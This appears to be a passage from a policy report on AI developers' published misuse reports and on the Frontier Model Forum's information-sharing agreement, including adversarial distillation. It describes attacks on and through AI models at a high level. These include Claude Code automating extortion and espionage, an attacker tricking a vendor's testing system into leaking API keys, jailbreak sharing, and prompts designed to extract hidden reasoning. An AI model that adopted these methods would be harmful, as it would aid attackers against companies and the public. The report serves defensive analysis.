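Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union accepted that privacy laws often allow security work, but told Defense One he was more concerned that technology companies are unclear about how else they use the data. Sharing makes this concern harder to resolve, and OpenAI and Microsoft didn't explain in their posts whether they shared the text of any conversations with each other.

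The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected what it called "groundless smears and accusations". The companies had good reasons to withhold indicators, but doing so left outsiders with no way to check who was behind the accounts.

Gary McGraw, a computer security specialist, asked in Bajak's story why companies were selling defensive tools for a problem they were helping to create, instead of building more secure models. Microsoft's post does promote Copilot for Security, its AI product for defenders. This commercial motive is a reason to want evidence that others can check, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

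Microsoft said it published the report to tell defenders about early, incremental moves by well-known groups and how it was countering them. The report also gave people outside the companies real cases to discuss. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, welcomed it as tangible evidence of misuse that AI safety researchers had predicted. These benefits seem worth having even without indicators, particularly when so little was public.

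The disclosure was also easy to make, because the companies could report that they had caught spies from four countries and that their models had barely helped the spies. A developer whose model had played a large part in a serious attack would have much more to lose by publishing.

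## 2024 to 2026: Misuse reports published by each AI developer

Misuse reports published after the February 2024 disclosure describe more serious cases, including some in which a model did most of the attacker's work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a series, and Microsoft covers the subject in its wider reporting on hackers. Threat actors often use several companies' models, so readers have to combine the reports to get the full picture, and the developers have done little to make that easy.

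### The four series

OpenAI published a report roughly every four months from February 2024 to February 2026. Every case in the first report was a state-linked hacking group, but the mix has since changed. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five influence operations, which are attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Two came from Russia and the others from China, Iran and an Israeli company. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) contained eight cases, and OpenAI described ten more that June. Of the seven cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), four were influence operations and two were scams. In the seventh, users probably based in China drafted emails to US officials in the name of a consulting firm.

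Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025, then none until September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* calls the latest the company's most detailed account of misuse. That report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes six hacking groups and nine influence cases from the previous nine months. It also covers surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The threat actors include suspected state hackers, criminals, spyware companies and propaganda institutions.

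Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published its first report in January 2025 and its second, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), that November. It has since published roughly quarterly, with *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in February and reports of the same title in May, September and November. Google doesn't number its cases, but the November 2025 report names six state-backed groups from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Google owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients, so Google's reports cover attacks that used other companies' models as well as its own, Gemini.

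Microsoft's reports on AI misuse are harder to count because its findings mostly appear in reports about particular hackers or methods, such as the February 2024 profiles and *AI as tradecraft* in 2026.

The developers also differ in what they release. OpenAI names some websites and article headlines. In May 2024, it said it had shared detailed indicators with industry peers, but it did not include them in the announcement. The text of Google's November 2025 and May 2026 reports describes malicious programs and methods without listing indicators. Anthropic's September 2026 report discloses the most, including attackers' internet addresses, websites or social media accounts for many of its cases.

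| Developer | Dates of reports | Most common subjects | Indicators in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Feb, May and Oct 2024; Feb, Jun and Oct 2025; Feb 2026 | Influence operations, scams, state hackers | Some websites and headlines |
| Anthropic | Mar, Aug and Nov 2025; Sep 2026 | Hacking, influence operations, surveillance | Lists for many cases in 2026 |
| Google | Jan and Nov 2025; Feb, May, Sep and Nov 2026 | State hackers, criminals, malicious software | No lists in the text of Nov 2025 or May 2026 |
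| Microsoft | Feb 2024, then within wider reporting | State hackers | None in Feb 2024 |

### Cases from 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI described a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that it called "Peer Review". The users wrote sales pitches for a tool that would search social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. One user asked ChatGPT to fix the tool's code. But the tool did not appear to run on OpenAI's models, and the code most often referenced Meta's Llama 3.1. OpenAI could not see whether anyone had used the tool, and wrote that judging the impact would require information from others, including the operators of open models.

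OpenAI found a surveillance project because the people behind it wanted help with paperwork and debugging. Meta, which made the model meant to do the surveillance, probably had little to add. The code called for Ollama, a program people generally use to run models on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them, so Meta had no record of the model's use.

The August 2025 report by Anthropic (2025) described a much more damaging case, in which a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to extort 17 organisations within a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, religious groups and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. These numbers come from *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025), a summary of a story in The Verge. The criminal had the model carry out much of the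 attack, whereas the hackers OpenAI and Microsoft had reported eighteen months earlier asked for help with scripts and translations.

Anthropic's November 2025 report described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign in which Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to the certification company AI CERTs. That percentage counts steps, and a campaign has many small technical steps but only a few decisions about whom to attack and what to do with the results. In the later cases that Anthropic studied, people still made those decisions. Several of the most serious break-ins in its 2026 report came from operations in which a person directed every step, so a highly automated operation isn't necessarily more harmful.

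Google's report of the same month was about malicious programs that query an AI model while they run. It listed five programs with new AI features, of which three had appeared in real attacks and two were experiments. APT28, the Russian military intelligence group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, used one of the three against Ukraine. This was the first time Google had seen a program query a language model during a live attack. The model was Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the program reached it through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. None of the activity passed through Gemini, so Google learned of this case in its role as a security company.

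### An attack on some thirty AI companies

The 2026 case most relevant to whether AI developers should share intelligence involves a Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020. The criminal had broken into hotel booking and financial technology companies, and then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's API keys, which are codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. Several AI developers had issued the keys.

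The attacker used them to continue its attacks on the vendor and on unrelated targets. It then attacked about thirty AI companies from the same infrastructure in roughly four days, repeating one method that had worked and adjusting it slightly each time. It wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but never got it. Anthropic reports that its own systems were not breached.

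This is the closest parallel among AI companies to the attacks on US banks in 2012 and 2013. One attacker used the same method on target after target, so a warning from the first company could have helped the rest. Each developer whose keys were stolen also had a direct interest in a warning, because someone was using its models at a customer's expense. But a center that took a week to check a report and send an alert would have sent it after the episode was over. Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence with industry partners and authorities where appropriate, but it doesn't say whether any of the thirty companies received a warning in time.

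Stolen keys also make account details, the indicators that developers would most naturally exchange, less useful. Another actor in the report, a French-speaking activist, attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' real owners. Sharing the account details would have identified those owners, who were victims, instead of the attacker. A description of the attacker's methods would have been more useful.

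### Threat actors that use several companies' models

By late 2025, OpenAI was increasingly finding threat actors who seemed to use more than one AI model. In one OpenAI case from 2026, a user probably in Russia used ChatGPT to write articles and posts about African politics. The user also asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter a picture that seemed to have come from Gemini. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta.

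Some groups routinely switch between models. In May 2026, Google described a China-linked group, UNC5673, that used software to combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into a single pool. If one company closes an account, the group can presumably keep using the others. Each of the three developers would see only a fraction of the group's requests, which might not look alarming on its own.

Refusing a request, like banning an account, may not stop an operation. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later returned with status reports to edit, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a wider effort that involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and mostly Chinese AI models that the organisation ran itself.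 OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of these claims.

In another case, Google found that criminals planned to exploit a software flaw unknown to the program's maker. Google had high confidence that they had used AI to find and exploit the flaw, but it didn't believe the AI was Gemini, and nobody has identified the model. Google's warning to the maker may have prevented the attack. But the model's developer may not have known that the criminals had used its model, in which case it could not have looked for their other work.

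In the clearest published example of one rival warning another, OpenAI told Anthropic about activity on its platform by someone who had returned after an earlier ban. Anthropic investigated and removed an account that was producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary Kenyans. The warning closely resembles Developer A's message to Developer B about the invoice gang. Unlike the example in the February 2024 report, it involved two direct competitors with no stake in each other.

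The case was also an easy one because neither company would have had to admit to much. The posts apparently never reached real people outside the network, and a tip about Kenyan political marketing gives a competitor little insight into OpenAI's safeguards. The case still shows that rivals do send such warnings, though one example can't show how often.

### The difficulty of combining the reports

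Combining evidence can reveal what no single report would. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI found one ChatGPT account being used to write articles for two Iranian influence operations that other researchers had reported as separate. Outsiders face several obstacles in making similar connections between the developers' reports, starting with names.

| Threat actor | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
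|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian military intelligence hackers | Forest Blizzard | Forest Blizzard | – | APT28, FROZENLAKE |
| North Korean hackers | Emerald Sleet | Emerald Sleet, later Velvet Chollima | – | – |
| Russian espionage group | Midnight Blizzard | – | GTG-20006 (probable match) | – |

The reports usually give some alternative names, so readers can match the well-known groups with some effort. Malicious programs also go by different names. Google calls APT28's program PROMPTSTEAL, while Ukraine's cyber response team calls it LAMEHUG. Even one company's labels can change. AI CERTs gives the name of the group behind the November 2025 espionage campaign as GTG-1002, while Anthropic's 2026 report uses GTG-10002 for what appears to be the same group.

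Obscure actors are harder to match across companies' reports than famous ones. In 2026, OpenAI described the Russian user who wrote about African politics. An article published under that operation's invented byline praised Russia's presence in the Central African Republic. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking user who ran propaganda through a radio station in that country's capital. The two users could be colleagues, competitors or strangers. OpenAI named its case after a joke about the Nobel Prize and Anthropic gave its case a number, so readers can't link the two without details that only the companies hold.

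The developers' reports also differ in format. When a hacker asks a model to write a deceptive email, OpenAI files the request under "LLM-Supported Social Engineering", one of the categories Microsoft proposed in 2024. Google files a similar request under "Phishing", with a code from MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. Anthropic's 2026 report uses its own terms for the stages of an attack, in diagrams that vary from case to case. Anyone who wanted to know how often attackers use models for phishing would have to read every case and sort it by hand.

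The total would still be doubtful, because the companies count different things. Google lists malicious programs and groups, while OpenAI usually counts clusters of accounts. Anthropic's nine influence cases could equally count as 14, because one covers four Russian state-media operations and another covers three Iranian ones. In hacking cases, some numbers refer to targets and others to victims. Anthropic reports that a group in China targeted roughly fifty organisations but describes only a few successful break-ins, whereas all 17 organisations counted in the 2025 extortion case had been extorted.

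OpenAI and Anthropic both rate the severity of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. The scale runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6. OpenAI puts an operation in Category 2 if it was active on several platforms but there is no evidence that real people picked up its content, and in Category 4 if it reached mainstream media.

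Anthropic seems to apply the scale less consistently. It put a network of a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysia in Category 2 because the content had not spread beyond the network. It put a fake news operation in Bangladesh in Category 3, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Anthropic may have had unpublished reasons, but on the published evidence, the Bangladeshi case looks like Category 2. Averaging the two companies' scores would therefore mix slightly different scales.

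Hacking and fraud have no equivalent scale. Anthropic considers how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth. OpenAI tends to ask whether its model gave the attacker a new ability, and Google tends to ask whether a program is experimental or in use. These questions are reasonable, but none produces a score that a reader could compare across companies. A bank deciding which of two reported groups to worry about would find it more useful to know how many banks each had attacked.

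### Who benefits from publication

AI developers can use other companies' public reports to recognise malicious activity on their own services. OpenAI banned dozens of accounts after comparing their behaviour with what Microsoft and Google had published about a job scheme. The people involved, possibly North Korean, used false identities to get remote work at Western companies. That August, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers were using Claude for the same purpose. OpenAI could make the comparison from the published method, even though the applicants' names and accounts would have changed.

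Potential victims benefit most when a report leads to something that protects them automatically. While a suspected North Korean hacker was getting help with code, OpenAI noticed web addresses for downloading malicious programs, which security companies didn't seem to know about. It submitted the addresses to an online scanning service. OpenAI reported that several companies' products now detect the programs, so their customers are protected without having to read anything.

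Published reports give lawmakers evidence and give the public warnings about common patterns, such as OpenAI's account of how romance scams move from a first message to a request for money. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, cited reports by Google and Anthropic, both Forum members, when he told a House subcommittee that state-linked hackers and unskilled criminals were already using advanced models. Private alerts could not have been used this way because a committee can't cite messages its members aren't allowed to see.

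Attackers can also read these reports. In 2025, an Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. The disclosure helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. Google described the mistake without publishing the address or the key, but other hackers could still learn to remove such details before asking a model for help.

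By 2026, Anthropic had found that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the method it described in November 2025. The more likely cause seems to be attack software that works in a similar way and was already freely available, though Anthropic's report might have helped the method spread.

### Free-riding and the limits of a public report

Publishing doesn't stop free-riding, because a developer that never publishes can still read every report and can't be shut out. But publishers have a different reason to contribute from ISAC members, who mostly hope for useful reports in return. A publisher can gain a reputation with customers, journalists and lawmakers even if its rivals publish nothing. Gal-Or and Ghose's model depends on this kind of reward, since its firms share because customers notice. Anyone can also see which developers have published, whereas FS-ISAC alerts usually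 don't identify their source to other members.

This reward depends more on an interesting story than on a useful list of accounts. The account details and exact prompts that would best help a rival developer are the most sensitive, so they will probably stay in private channels, including the one that Frontier Model Forum members set up in 2025.

Public reports are also slow. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity back to December 2025, so some of its indicators could have been nine months old when it was published. Tostes and colleagues found that some kinds of indicator are mostly out of date within weeks. Anthropic had already shared intelligence on its cases with partners and authorities where it thought this appropriate, and those partners may have received the indicators while they were still current. Everyone else can use the old addresses mainly to search past records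 for signs that the attacker had already been in their systems.

### Selective reports and marketing

Critics often say that developers choose which cases to publish and that outsiders can't check them. After Anthropic's November 2025 espionage report, some researchers urged caution because there had been little independent validation, according to AI CERTs. Only Anthropic had the conversations needed to check the report's most striking claim, which was about how much of the work the model had done.

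Anthropic writes that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It separately analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts may represent fewer operations, since one person can hold many accounts (the man behind the Bangladeshi fake news used 29), but the published hacking cases still appear to be a small sample. Google reports that attackers, like ordinary users, mostly use AI for research and help with technical problems.

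Selective reporting could make misuse look more or less serious than it is. A company that sells security products benefits from alarming cases. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced the company's November 2026 report, promoted its AI defence product alongside the findings. AI developers also benefit if their newest models appear safe. Anthropic reports that, apart from one case of distillation, none of its 2026 misuse cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it credits their safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic could also have failed to detect misuse of those models.

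OpenAI's February 2025 report tied its cases to a political argument about protecting "democratic AI" from authoritarian states, and both cases it highlighted in support came from China. OpenAI had evidence for those cases, but a reader might still ask what it found and left out.

However, several cases have support from outside the company that published them. Ukraine's response team reported APT28's program under its own name. Two months before Anthropic did, Microsoft described how a group later linked to Midnight Blizzard attacked people through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic found a company building a surveillance platform whose features closely matched those in a leaked brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023.

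This kind of support can confirm that an attack happened or that a company exists, but not what the model contributed. Indicators have the same limit. A researcher who had the attackers' internet addresses could look for them in victims' records and confirm the break-ins, but would still have to trust Anthropic on how much of the work Claude did. To test that claim, someone independent would need to read at least some of the conversations. The indicator lists in Anthropic's 2026 report are an improvement for defenders, but they answer only part of the criticism.

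*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) and CyberScoop describe how Google and Anthropic both reported, in the same week of September 2026, that AI was giving small attackers abilities once associated with states. The finding is more credible because the two companies see different data. However, their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both prefer striking cases and sell powerful AI, so they could share a bias.

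The developers' reports differ on influence operations. Google had not found the content that these groups made with Gemini anywhere online. OpenAI and Anthropic traced some of the content made with their models to newspapers in Latin America and a radio station in Africa. The difference may come from how hard each company searched, or from which groups used which model.

### Developers that publish little or nothing

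Two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, Amazon and Meta, do not appear to publish regular reports on misuse of their own AI models. The same seems to be true of xAI, which is not a member, and of the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models appear in cases reported by other companies.

Developers that don't publish reports on misuse of their own models aren't necessarily free-riding. Meta has contributed a good deal of intelligence about people who misuse AI, though not about those who misuse Llama. It has reported on scams and influence operations on its social networks, and it gave OpenAI the leads for at least two investigations. Developers also have less to report if they release models for download or if their business contracts bar them from keeping prompts.

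Other developers may not be looking for misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies the people responsible where it can, and bans them. A company without such a team would find few cases and have nothing to publish or share, so outsiders could not tell it from a company with no misuse. A count of banned accounts from every developer, even without case studies, would help distinguish the two.

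## 2025 to 2026: The Frontier Model Forum agreement compared with a sharing center

On March 28, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about risks from their most advanced models. This is the closest thing AI developers have to an ISAC, and it gives them a private channel for details they leave out of their public misuse reports. But the agreement focuses on attacks against AI models and on large-scale dangers, so it may not cover much of the fraud and propaganda in those reports.

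### What members may share and how they may use it

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the FMF worked for about a year with its members' experts and lawyers to settle the agreement's scope and legal protections. Sharing under the agreement is voluntary and limited to members. Meserole, who heads the FMF, called it a "side agreement" in his June 2026 testimony to Congress and said that every member was party to it.

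The FMF does not appear to have published the text. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, but not the agreement. Outsiders have to rely on the FMF's summaries, which divide the information into three categories:

| Category | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data |
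| Threats | Threats directed at unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them | Threat actors, methods of attack, indicators |
| Capabilities of concern | Things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

Most of what an ISAC handles would fall under threats or vulnerabilities. Capabilities of concern have no real equivalent at FS-ISAC, because banks don't need to warn each other that their own products might help someone build a weapon. The FMF agreement therefore lets developers exchange threat intelligence and also share information about how dangerous their own products are becoming.

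In its May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum also listed nine ways in which members may use what they receive:

| Permitted use | What a member may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build profiles of threat actors |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at spotting odd behavior, unauthorized access or possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in its own systems |
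| Safeguards | Strengthen its defenses against known methods of attack |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including simulated attacks |
| Safe development of models | Correct known safety gaps, for instance with new training data |
| Safety research | Advance research into AI safety |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |

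The Traffic Light Protocol has no such limits on use. Under the Forum's agreement, a member that sends a rival its collection of jailbreaks at least has a promise that the rival will use them only for safety and security. Such a promise probably matters more to AI developers than to banks, because a bank can't do much with a malicious internet address except block it.

The line between safety and product improvement isn't always clear, however. A developer can use a set of difficult biology questions to test whether a model knows too much about viruses, but it could also train a model on the questions and answers to make it better at biology. The sender would have trouble telling which had happened, since it can't see how its rivals train their models. The FMF hasn't explained how it checks that members keep to the nine uses, or what it would do if one didn't.

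### Whether the agreement covers fraud and influence operations

Developer A's fourteen accounts are a useful test of the agreement's scope. The invoice group signed up and made ordinary requests, such as asking for an invoice in Portuguese, and the model answered them as usual. The group did not break into the model, and it would be a stretch to call its requests manipulation.

The FMF has kept roughly the same definition of threats throughout. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page was still using the original wording in June 2026. Applying the three categories to cases from the developers' misuse reports gives mixed results:

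| Case | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| A criminal uses stolen API keys and attacks about thirty AI companies | Yes, as unauthorized access |
| A group uses a jailbreak to obtain malicious code | Yes, at least for the jailbreak |
| A criminal uses Claude Code to extort 17 organisations | Probably, as evidence of a hacking capability |
| A company opens thousands of false accounts to copy a model's abilities | Apparently, since members have reportedly shared information about it |
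| The invoice group opens ordinary accounts | Doubtful |
| Someone writes batches of fake political posts aimed at Kenyans | Doubtful |

Even when a case fits, the agreement may not cover all the information about it. In the extortion case, for example, members could clearly discuss what the model had been able to do, but it is less clear whether the agreement would also let them exchange the criminal's email address and payment details.

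"Unauthorized access" can arguably be read more broadly. A company that copies a model usually does so by asking it ordinary questions from accounts that break the terms of service. If that counts as unauthorized access, so should the invoice group's return under new names after Developer A banned it. The permitted uses also include detecting "potential misuse", which would be odd if members could never share anything about misuse.

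In 2025, however, the FMF described the sharing as narrow and intended for key risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced cyber threats. Its May 2026 brief likewise limits the agreement to the most serious and distinctive risks of frontier AI, which existing channels handle badly. Fake invoices are neither distinctive to frontier AI nor a threat to national security. A foreign government's influence operation might qualify, but only if lawyers at both companies agreed it was serious enough.

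The agreement probably doesn't cover the invoice group unless the group used a jailbreak or stolen access. Developers can still warn each other directly, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the Kenyan political posts. Neither company has indicated that this warning went through the FMF. But a direct warning may not be covered by whatever legal protections the members spent a year arranging.

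### The agreement beside FS-ISAC

FS-ISAC has been running for much longer and has published much more about its rules. Its column lists the most recent figures and rules described earlier.

| | FMF agreement | FS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six | More than 7,000 in 2010 |
| Fees | Financial support for at least three years; amount not published | Based on a firm's industry and size |
| Staff analysts | Not disclosed | Staff assess reports and write alerts |
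| Anonymity | Not disclosed | Alerts omit the sender's name unless it agrees |
| Duty to contribute | None | None |
| Penalties | Not disclosed | Expulsion for breaching antitrust guidelines; no fixed penalty for leaks |
| Government role | No known access to what members share | Agencies receive a report only if the sender agrees |
| Published statistics | None on sharing | Membership, but not each member's contributions |

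The number of members probably explains several of the other differences. FS-ISAC needs staff to sort reports and route them to thousands of firms that don't know each other. The FMF has six members, so their specialists can talk directly, and it describes its role as bringing together the teams that build technical defenses.

A staffed desk would still help in an emergency. In 2026, one criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The FMF hasn't said whether anyone can send an urgent alert to all six members outside business hours, or whether most sharing takes place at scheduled meetings.

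The two bodies also select members differently. FS-ISAC mainly checks that an applicant is a genuine financial firm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists stricter requirements. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and it must publicly acknowledge their risks and publish guidelines for managing them. Its safety reviews must be able to delay a model's release, and it must support outside research and take part in the Forum's activities.

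These conditions should make members more comfortable sharing sensitive material, since every recipient has at least some safety staff and a public commitment to uphold. But the conditions also exclude the developers with the weakest safeguards. A criminal group that loses its accounts with Developer A would presumably prefer one of those developers to another careful one, so warnings may not reach the firms that most need them.

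The Frontier Model Forum keeps its sharing separate from reporting to regulators. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, it said it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". In a brief that month, it warned that companies will limit what they share if sharing exposes them to reporting requirements. Banks had a similar concern about the FBI's center in 1999. Meserole told Congress that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models.

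Sources differ on who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Meserole listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in June 2026, but a copy of the FMF's *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* home page names only the four founders, leaving out Amazon and Meta. This is weak evidence that Amazon and Meta have left. The same copy promotes a report from April 2025, almost a year after they joined, so its list may never have been complete. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written after late July 2026, still names all six. The FMF's list of publications from September includes no announcement of a departure.

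### What members are known to have shared

The FMF started with information that its members were making public anyway. Before the agreement, it notified researchers at other member firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's misuse reports. This carried little risk, since neither company revealed a secret. It could still be useful, because an engineer who could fix the same flaw at another company might not have read about the published jailbreak.

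The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members had since privately shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the arrangement to develop guidance on "dual-use prompts", requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus infects cells might come from a student or from someone planning an attack. The FMF said it had produced documents on how models should respond to such questions in biology and cybersecurity, along with data for testing the models.

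These examples are about models and their weaknesses, which companies can discuss without identifying any user. None is clearly about a particular threat actor. The update mentions an exchange of "threat related information", and Meserole's testimony says the FMF's private channel covers threat intelligence, so members may well have exchanged details about attackers too. But the FMF has given no example of one member using another's information to find and close an account.

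In May 2026, the FMF went further and wrote that information shared in the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it did not describe any of them. That could be reasonable caution, because explaining how a company fixed a jailbreak may help someone get around the fix. It also means outsiders can't tell whether the improvements were major or minor.

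Meserole advised Congress that sharing channels should favor meaningful information over volume. Participants in Automated Indicator Sharing received millions of indicators and often couldn't act on them, which supports his advice. A common way to rank problems would help. In November 2026, the FMF proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The rating is based on what abilities a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, and it resembles CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws. A member that receives fifty jailbreaks in a week could use the ratings to decide which to fix first.

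But a rating for jailbreaks would not help members compare threat actors, because a criminal with a crude jailbreak and a thousand stolen accounts may do more damage than a researcher with an ingenious jailbreak.

### What the FMF has not disclosed

The FMF has not published how many items members shared, how quickly they shared them or who contributed. The last omission matters most for judging whether free-riding is a problem. The FMF's statement that its members had successfully shared information would be accurate whether all six companies sent regular reports or one supplied nearly everything while the other five read it.

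The total number of indicators shared can be misleading. In 2024, a single company supplied most of the indicators in Automated Indicator Sharing, which the overall counts would not have shown.

Judging by public misuse reports, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft could be contributing most of the shared intelligence. But these reports may be a poor guide to private sharing, since Meta publishes little about misuse of its own models and has still given OpenAI useful leads.

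In a group of six, members would probably notice if one company came to every meeting and never shared anything. Pressure from the others might then work as it did in Sandia's simulation. Outsiders can't see whether the FMF asks quiet members if they have found nothing to share.

The FMF could publish useful figures without revealing secrets or naming companies. A yearly table might show the number of items in each category, how many members contributed to each, and the typical delay between discovery and sharing. But with only six members, journalists might guess from some of the figures who contributed least, and a company that feared this could object to the table or even leave. The FMF would have to weigh that risk against the value of showing that the arrangement works.

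If members knew that outsiders were watching the count, they might inflate it by sending more jailbreaks of little value. A second measure, such as how many items led a recipient to fix something, would be harder to inflate because it depends on the recipient.

### How distillation works and what Anthropic found

Adversarial distillation is the best-documented subject of sharing among members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). In the basic method, a company sends a large number of questions to a rival's powerful model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The FMF's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes several variations. Some of the most valuable target a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes out before answering. Developers usually hide the full reasoning from users, so a copier designs prompts to draw it out.

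Copiers can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's answers and explain the grades, then train the weaker model to earn higher grades. Each of these techniques also has legitimate uses. Many researchers ask one model to grade another, and developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so a single prompt seldom shows that a customer is copying a model.

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that it had copied from ChatGPT.

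In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation attempts. Anthropic gave the most detailed figures. According to Just Security, it reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax conducted more than 13 million of these and focused on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot was also interested in tool use, while DeepSeek focused on reasoning and used Claude to grade answers.

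The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, a number that a busy ordinary customer might also reach. The pattern is visible only when someone connects the accounts, which the people running them tried to prevent. Commercial resellers supplied the accounts, mixed the copying with unrelated requests, and replaced banned accounts within hours. One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 accounts at once. The FMF published its brief on February 23, the same day as Anthropic's post.

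### The sharing reported in April 2026

On April 6, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect adversarial distillation. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, described this as a plan the companies had announced. That seems to overstate how official it was, since Bloomberg attributed the news to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

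The resellers give the companies a reason to cooperate. If the same network opens accounts with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each company sees only part of it. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, has suggested that developers exchange information such as account indicators, the networks that traffic comes from, patterns of behavior, and hashed prompts.

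A hashed prompt works much like a file fingerprint. Anthropic could send OpenAI only the hash of a suspicious prompt, and OpenAI could compare it with hashes of its own customers' prompts, so neither company would have to show the other any customer's words. Hashes would catch a copier that sent the same long list of questions to several developers, but a copier that knew about the method could evade it by having software reword each question slightly.

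Lists of accounts would go out of date even faster, because the resellers replaced theirs within hours. Descriptions of behavior should stay useful longer, as Bianco's pyramid suggests. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that MiniMax redirected its copying within 24 hours when Anthropic released a new model. A warning that thousands of accounts tend to switch to a new model at once might therefore still be useful long after every account on the original list was gone.

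It is unclear how much of this the companies shared. In June, two months after Bloomberg's report, Meserole told Congress that FMF members "had to take a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, because of antitrust law. He said they had not discussed how to counter it at all. A Just Security article that quotes him makes the stronger claim that US companies are not collaborating to stop distillation. Its writers had helped develop a bill to ease the antitrust restrictions, so they had reason to emphasise the problem, but the quotations support much of their account.

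These accounts are consistent if the companies exchanged some signs of distillation but didn't plan a joint response. IAPS describes their sharing as "ad hoc", which fits this explanation. For example, Anthropic could have told Google what a reseller's network looked like, while each company decided for itself which accounts to ban and which customers to check more carefully.

No published evidence shows that the sharing reduced distillation. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. If he is right, copying apparently continued after the companies began to cooperate. IAPS argues that detection alone was never likely to deter the copiers, because they gain far more from copying than they lose when some of their accounts are shut down.

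### The US advisory and the Chinese response

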